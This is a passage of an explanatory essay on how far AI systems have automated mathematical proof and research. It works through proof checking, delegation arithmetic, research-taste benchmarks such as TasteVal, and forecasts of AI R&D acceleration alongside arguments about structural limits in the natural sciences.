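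The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed on 24 November. The conjecture concerns how many edges the shortest route between two corners of a polyhedron can need. On a cube, three edges are always enough. Warren Hirsch suggested in 1957 that a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions never needs more than n − d edges, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit only slightly, so mathematicians still hoped for a somewhat larger limit that grows as a fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof, which passed a check in Lean, shows that no such limit exists. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, called this one of the field's two big open problems in a November 2026 post, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*

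Outsiders cannot easily tell how much people steered this work. According to Quanta, OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May. Torres cites a Quanta report that most results in OpenAI's large release of 6 October came from a single prompt, in contrast to Alpöge's months of guidance.

Two human researchers, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis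 Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it. An AI proof can therefore be readable, and the Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, is an extreme case.

In each of these cases, people had already stated the problem and decided that it was important, often decades earlier. The proofs show that AI can find new and deep arguments, but they don't show that it can choose what to work on.

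### Why repeated attempts pay off in mathematics

A reliable checker lets a system make many attempts and keep only the ones that work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. But attempts by copies of one model are not fully independent, because the copies tend to produce the same ideas. And if the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts won't help.

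Checking each step of a proof helps even more. Suppose a proof needs ten intermediate results, and a system has a 10% chance of proving each one per attempt. The chance of proving all ten in a single attempt is one in ten billion. If the system can check each result separately and keep the ones that pass, it needs only about ten attempts for each, or about 100 in total. This assumes that someone has already found the right ten intermediate results, which can be the hardest part. Much of Alpöge's guidance helped with this part.

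In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The human input was mostly encouragement. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the work involved 60 subagents and 650 failed ideas. Those failures don't make the proof any less valid, whereas in an experimental science one success after 650 failures would look like luck. They do show how much computing the result took.

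The same approach works for problems where a program can score an answer without proving anything. Mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best-scoring ones, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

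### When the check is slow or unreliable

Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successes. Suppose a check accepts a share s of correct results and a share f of wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are correct is then

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts, n, does not appear in this formula because making more attempts increases both the correct results and the wrong ones that pass by the same factor. The table assumes that 1% of all candidates are correct. The figures for the laboratory test are typical design targets, and those for Sakana's automated reviewer come from comparing it with a conference's decisions, which are a poor guide to correctness.

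| Check | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, with the right statement | 100% | Practically none | Practically all |
| One laboratory test | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Sakana's automated reviewer | 83% | 52% | 1.6% |

The reviewer barely improves on picking candidates at random. The laboratory test is much better, and requiring a second, independent positive result would raise its figure from 14% to 72%. But each test takes days or weeks, uses up materials and needs skilled people. Biological results also depend on the conditions. Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidate KIRA6, for example, was clearly selective in only one of four cell lines. A theorem doesn't depend on laboratory conditions, so it doesn't need to be proved again in a second laboratory.

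This suggests that AI progresses fastest where results are easy to check with certainty. The cases so far fit this well, but other factors could contribute. Mathematics needs no physical equipment, and mathematicians publish their reasoning in unusually full detail, which gives language models good material to learn from. Developers can also train models on problems with checkable answers, so easy checking may improve the models as well as the search for a particular proof.

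Running an experiment can also be much easier than checking what it shows. The agents in the six-day test produced results easily, but no program could check whether those results answered the question.

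## What the limits mean for forecasts of automated science

Many forecasters expect AI agents to take over research well beyond mathematics. In the most common version, agents first automate the work that AI companies do to improve their own models. The improved models then do this work faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, and later speed up the rest of science. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

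Each step could fail on its own. Agents might do most of a company's research without making that research much faster, and faster AI research might do little for a biologist who is waiting for cells to grow.

The predicted dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. The table compares METR's statement with a goal from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, and an extrapolation by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

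| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Full recursive self-improvement | Perhaps in under a year, by "naive extrapolation" |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| METR | Agents match human researchers on challenging projects that last months | In under a decade, if trends hold |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster) |

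OpenAI says it has already met an earlier goal of building a "research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is far broader than OpenAI's goal, since it includes occupations such as law and management. The panel's median could therefore still be right even if OpenAI reaches its goal in 2028. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical proofs. Its medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century.

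Forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In mathematics, the more significant discoveries arrived roughly two years early.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

The most direct evidence comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that employees give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

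Coding agents' success depends heavily on the task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could greatly affect the average success rate. If researchers gave agents only those two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 60% would raise the average from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also lower the average, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks.

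The September figures also probably leave out many open-ended tasks, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the November figures count only unaided successes.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the same trend differently, by tracking how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude also produced some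 of the ratings on which these figures depend.

Neither company's figures show whether research as a whole is moving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. Using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, they found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate for all developers combined is 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

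Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where benchmarks work best. Even there, AI R&D capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

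A doubling of research speed leads to a second doubling only if each improvement in the models makes research faster again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck that would prevent this, but OpenAI's researchers described one in interviews with the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, although agents had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

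### When delegation saves time

A success rate of 46% sounds too low to be useful, but whether it is depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability q, and checking its work takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. The person's expected time is then

c + (1 − q) × T

Without the agent the task takes T hours, so delegation saves time only if

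c < q × T

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the limit is 0.46 × 3, or about 1.4 hours. At March's success rate, it was 0.7 hours. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, it is 2.1 hours.

The formula assumes that the person can do something else while the agent works, that writing the instructions takes no time, that a failed attempt is worthless and that the check is always right. Dropping these assumptions can make delegation look either better or worse. Half an hour of writing instructions and an hour of checking would be enough to cancel the gain on the three-hour task. But a failed attempt often contains usable code, which makes delegation more attractive than the formula suggests. A check that misses errors is the most dangerous case, because the person appears to save time but loses it later.

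Monitoring a training run suits delegation well because a person could spend up to 79% of the task's length on checking and still save time. Code for serving models has a much lower success rate, but automatic tests can catch many of its faults in minutes. Open-ended research has neither a high success rate nor quick checks. If an agent has a 10% chance of properly answering a question that would take a person 60 working days, delegation saves time only if someone can judge the answer in less than six days. The experts in the six-day test needed days to grade each paper.

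Long projects bring another difficulty, because errors accumulate. If a project has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any single error ruins the result, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This assumes the errors are independent and nobody catches them. If the agent caught and repaired half of its errors, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole project 60% of the time. If it caught and repaired 80%, the project would succeed 82% of the time. Catching errors can help as much as making fewer of them, but only if the agent also repairs them. Agents in the 800-run study often failed to repair the errors they found.

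OpenAI's figures suggest that errors accumulate more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If a task of four to eight hours were equivalent to two consecutive tasks of two to four hours, with independent errors that nobody repaired, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would give 0.46², or 21%, on the longer one. OpenAI estimates 35%. Agents may be catching some of their own mistakes, or some tasks may suit agents at any length while others don't, so that an agent that completes the first half will probably complete the second.

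### Good taste when there is a score

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the judgment that agents seemed to lack in open-ended tests. It covers choosing problems worth solving, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two and found that the best model already outperforms human experts.

TasteVal has eight unpublished machine-learning tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code and runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next experiment. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single powerful GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

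The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the same score. If the model takes 20 hours to match the expert's best result after 40 hours, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes behind the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn instead find when the expert first reached the model's final score.

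Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to reaching the expert's result in about 17 hours instead of 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Performance, measured only by the score at the end of the 40 hours, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Most of the recent gain has therefore come from models reaching good results sooner rather than from better final results.

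A difference in feedback helps reconcile the TasteVal results with the agents' poor judgment elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both of the papers that experts rejected in the six-day test. On TasteVal, the same model had a multiplier of 0.84, which made it nearly as efficient as the best expert, although the confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 1.78. A program scored each TasteVal experiment, so the model did not need to decide what would count as progress. Nobody could provide such a score in the six-day test.

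Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding it on four tasks. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how the program calculated it.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

The multipliers fell by half or slightly more, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the version without the score, and they might have done worse on it too.

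Some of the faults from open-ended tests also appeared on TasteVal. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When a score is available, a later measurement can correct such a mistake. An agent that has to decide from one small test whether an idea is worth pursuing may never get that correction.

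TasteVal also gives little evidence of originality. A Claude model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. Most tuned a known method or combined several. The experts' submissions contained no truly new components either. About 72% of them combined existing methods, and only 8% changed the structure of one. Forty hours on one GPU may favour careful recombination of known methods by both experts and models.

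### Choosing the question

TasteVal gives everyone the same problem, so it doesn't measure how well they choose problems. Three other tests from 2026 come closer to measuring that, and models did worse on all of them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced researchers compare AI safety research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which they had strong and largely matching preferences. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would do at least that well about one time in 25, so it is much less certain that the model beats guessing than that it falls short of human researchers.

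*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. TasteVal measures skill at designing studies, but not at choosing questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The agents matched human communities in broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The measure rewards agents for predicting what researchers will do. This is a weakness because researchers do not always choose well, and a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would score badly.

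The distinction matters because some forecasts use research taste as an input. The AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, gives a 51% probability that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate indefinitely. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the model, that probability rose to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and say the result is an upper bound if models' ability to choose problems improves more slowly than the skills they measured.

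### The part that does not speed up

Even excellent agents can speed up a project only as far as its slowest parts allow. Suppose agents do a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Ten times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
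| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If agents do half of a project ten times faster, the whole project finishes 1.8 times as fast, and the other half takes up 91% of the new total time. OpenAI expects that, as automation progresses, the least automatable tasks will likewise take more of its own researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that the supply of computing power may also hold research back.

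The formula implies that research at Anthropic would speed up by a factor of 1.35 if Claude instantly did the 26% of work that it leads there and nothing else changed. Automation alone would explain METR's factor of 1.9 only if agents eliminated at least 47% of the working time. If both figures are right, agents must also save much of the time on work that people still lead, or other causes, such as more computing power, must contribute. The first explanation is plausible, since IT之家 reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

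For science in general, the best evidence so far comes from *AI in Science* (September 2026), in which Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

The saved time does not turn directly into findings. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The figures are scientists' own estimates, and backlogs could also have grown because scientists became more ambitious. But we would also expect backlogs to grow if AI speeds up generating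 hypotheses more than running the experiments that test them.

Agents could also shorten the slow part by choosing better experiments, a possibility the formula ignores. If a drug project spends 30% of its time on reading and analysis and 70% on laboratory work, agents that did the reading and analysis instantly would let it finish 1.4 times as fast. If they also halved the number of experiments needed by choosing them better, it would finish 2.9 times as fast.

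TasteVal's result could be very important because it suggests that good choices can replace a large amount of experimental time. But its experiments took hours, and a program scored them in minutes with little noise. Nobody has shown that the same models can halve the number of experiments in a biology laboratory, where a result takes weeks and may be wrong.

### Are the limits structural?

Some researchers think better models will not remove these obstacles. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attribute the obstacles in the natural sciences to how developers train and use AI systems, not to a lack of scale. They accept that current systems are useful assistants, and they exempt mathematics from their argument because its results are easy to check.

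Much of the argument concerns knowledge that scientists don't publish. In solid-state battery research, for instance, specialists know which published recipes need unstated adjustments and which materials several groups have tried and quietly abandoned. A language model trained on papers learns mostly from successes. In a 2016 experiment that Bisht and colleagues cite, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model partly on failed, previously unpublished attempts to make certain crystals. The conditions it chose for new compounds succeeded more often than those chosen by experienced chemists.

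That experiment supports the view that missing knowledge limits the models, but it also suggests a way to fix the problem. The knowledge was in laboratory notebooks, and a model could learn from it once someone supplied it. An automated laboratory that records every attempt would produce such data continuously. Skills that scientists cannot put into words are harder to pass on, although the annotated video of laboratory work that Bisht and colleagues recommend might capture some of them.

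Physical feedback is a separate obstacle, because a computer can propose materials far faster than anyone can make and measure them. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and independent researchers had made 736 of them by the time the work was published. Nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

Bisht and colleagues also worry that language models all think alike. Developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ideas. To look for the effect, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers on materials science and biology. Each model proposed ten new hypotheses for every paper. A program turned each proposal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of vectors:

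similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of answers from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct hypotheses in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
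| Distinct hypotheses in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The lower two rows use a measure that counts ten identical answers as one hypothesis and ten unrelated answers as ten. By this measure, asking ten models instead of one added less than one distinct hypothesis. A laboratory that uses several companies' models to get independent hypotheses therefore gets less variety than it might expect.

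The experiment is weaker evidence for a structural limit. All the proposals for a paper extend that same paper, so they are bound to resemble one another, and the scores mean little without a comparison to proposals from ten scientists. Vectors of this kind also capture the subject of a text better than its exact claim, so the opposite hypotheses "zinc speeds up tumour growth" and "zinc slows down tumour growth" would look very similar. To show that training on human preferences causes the similarity, someone would have to compare the same models before and after that training.

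A good deal of evidence supports the opposing view that these limits shrink with each generation of models. OpenAI's unaided success rate doubled in seven months. The strongest agent in Lee and colleagues' test did far better on the integrity check than the weaker ones. On TasteVal, submissions that structurally changed an existing method were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol and then became more common.

Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and changed their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the harness for only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better harnesses will not solve the problem, but the same result also supports the opposing view that a better model might. They reply that a larger model trained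 on the same successful papers, towards the same familiar answers, will repeat the same ideas more fluently.

Past trends are not enough to forecast automated science, because they mostly come from tasks with a reliable measure of success. Chen and colleagues see choosing research directions as the step that keeps people involved. They distinguish checking whether a direction succeeded, which better verification would make easier, from deciding what deserves evaluation in the first place, which it would not. Nearly all the papers in their survey take the goal as given and study how a system can get closer to it.

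The structural argument is weakest for the first step of the forecast, the automation of AI research, because those experiments run on computers, the companies can log every failure, and a benchmark often provides a usable score. It is much stronger for the last step, from better AI to faster science in general, because agents there depend on materials, instruments and living cells. An AI company could therefore come close to automating its own research while a biology laboratory with access to the same models still waits weeks for each result.
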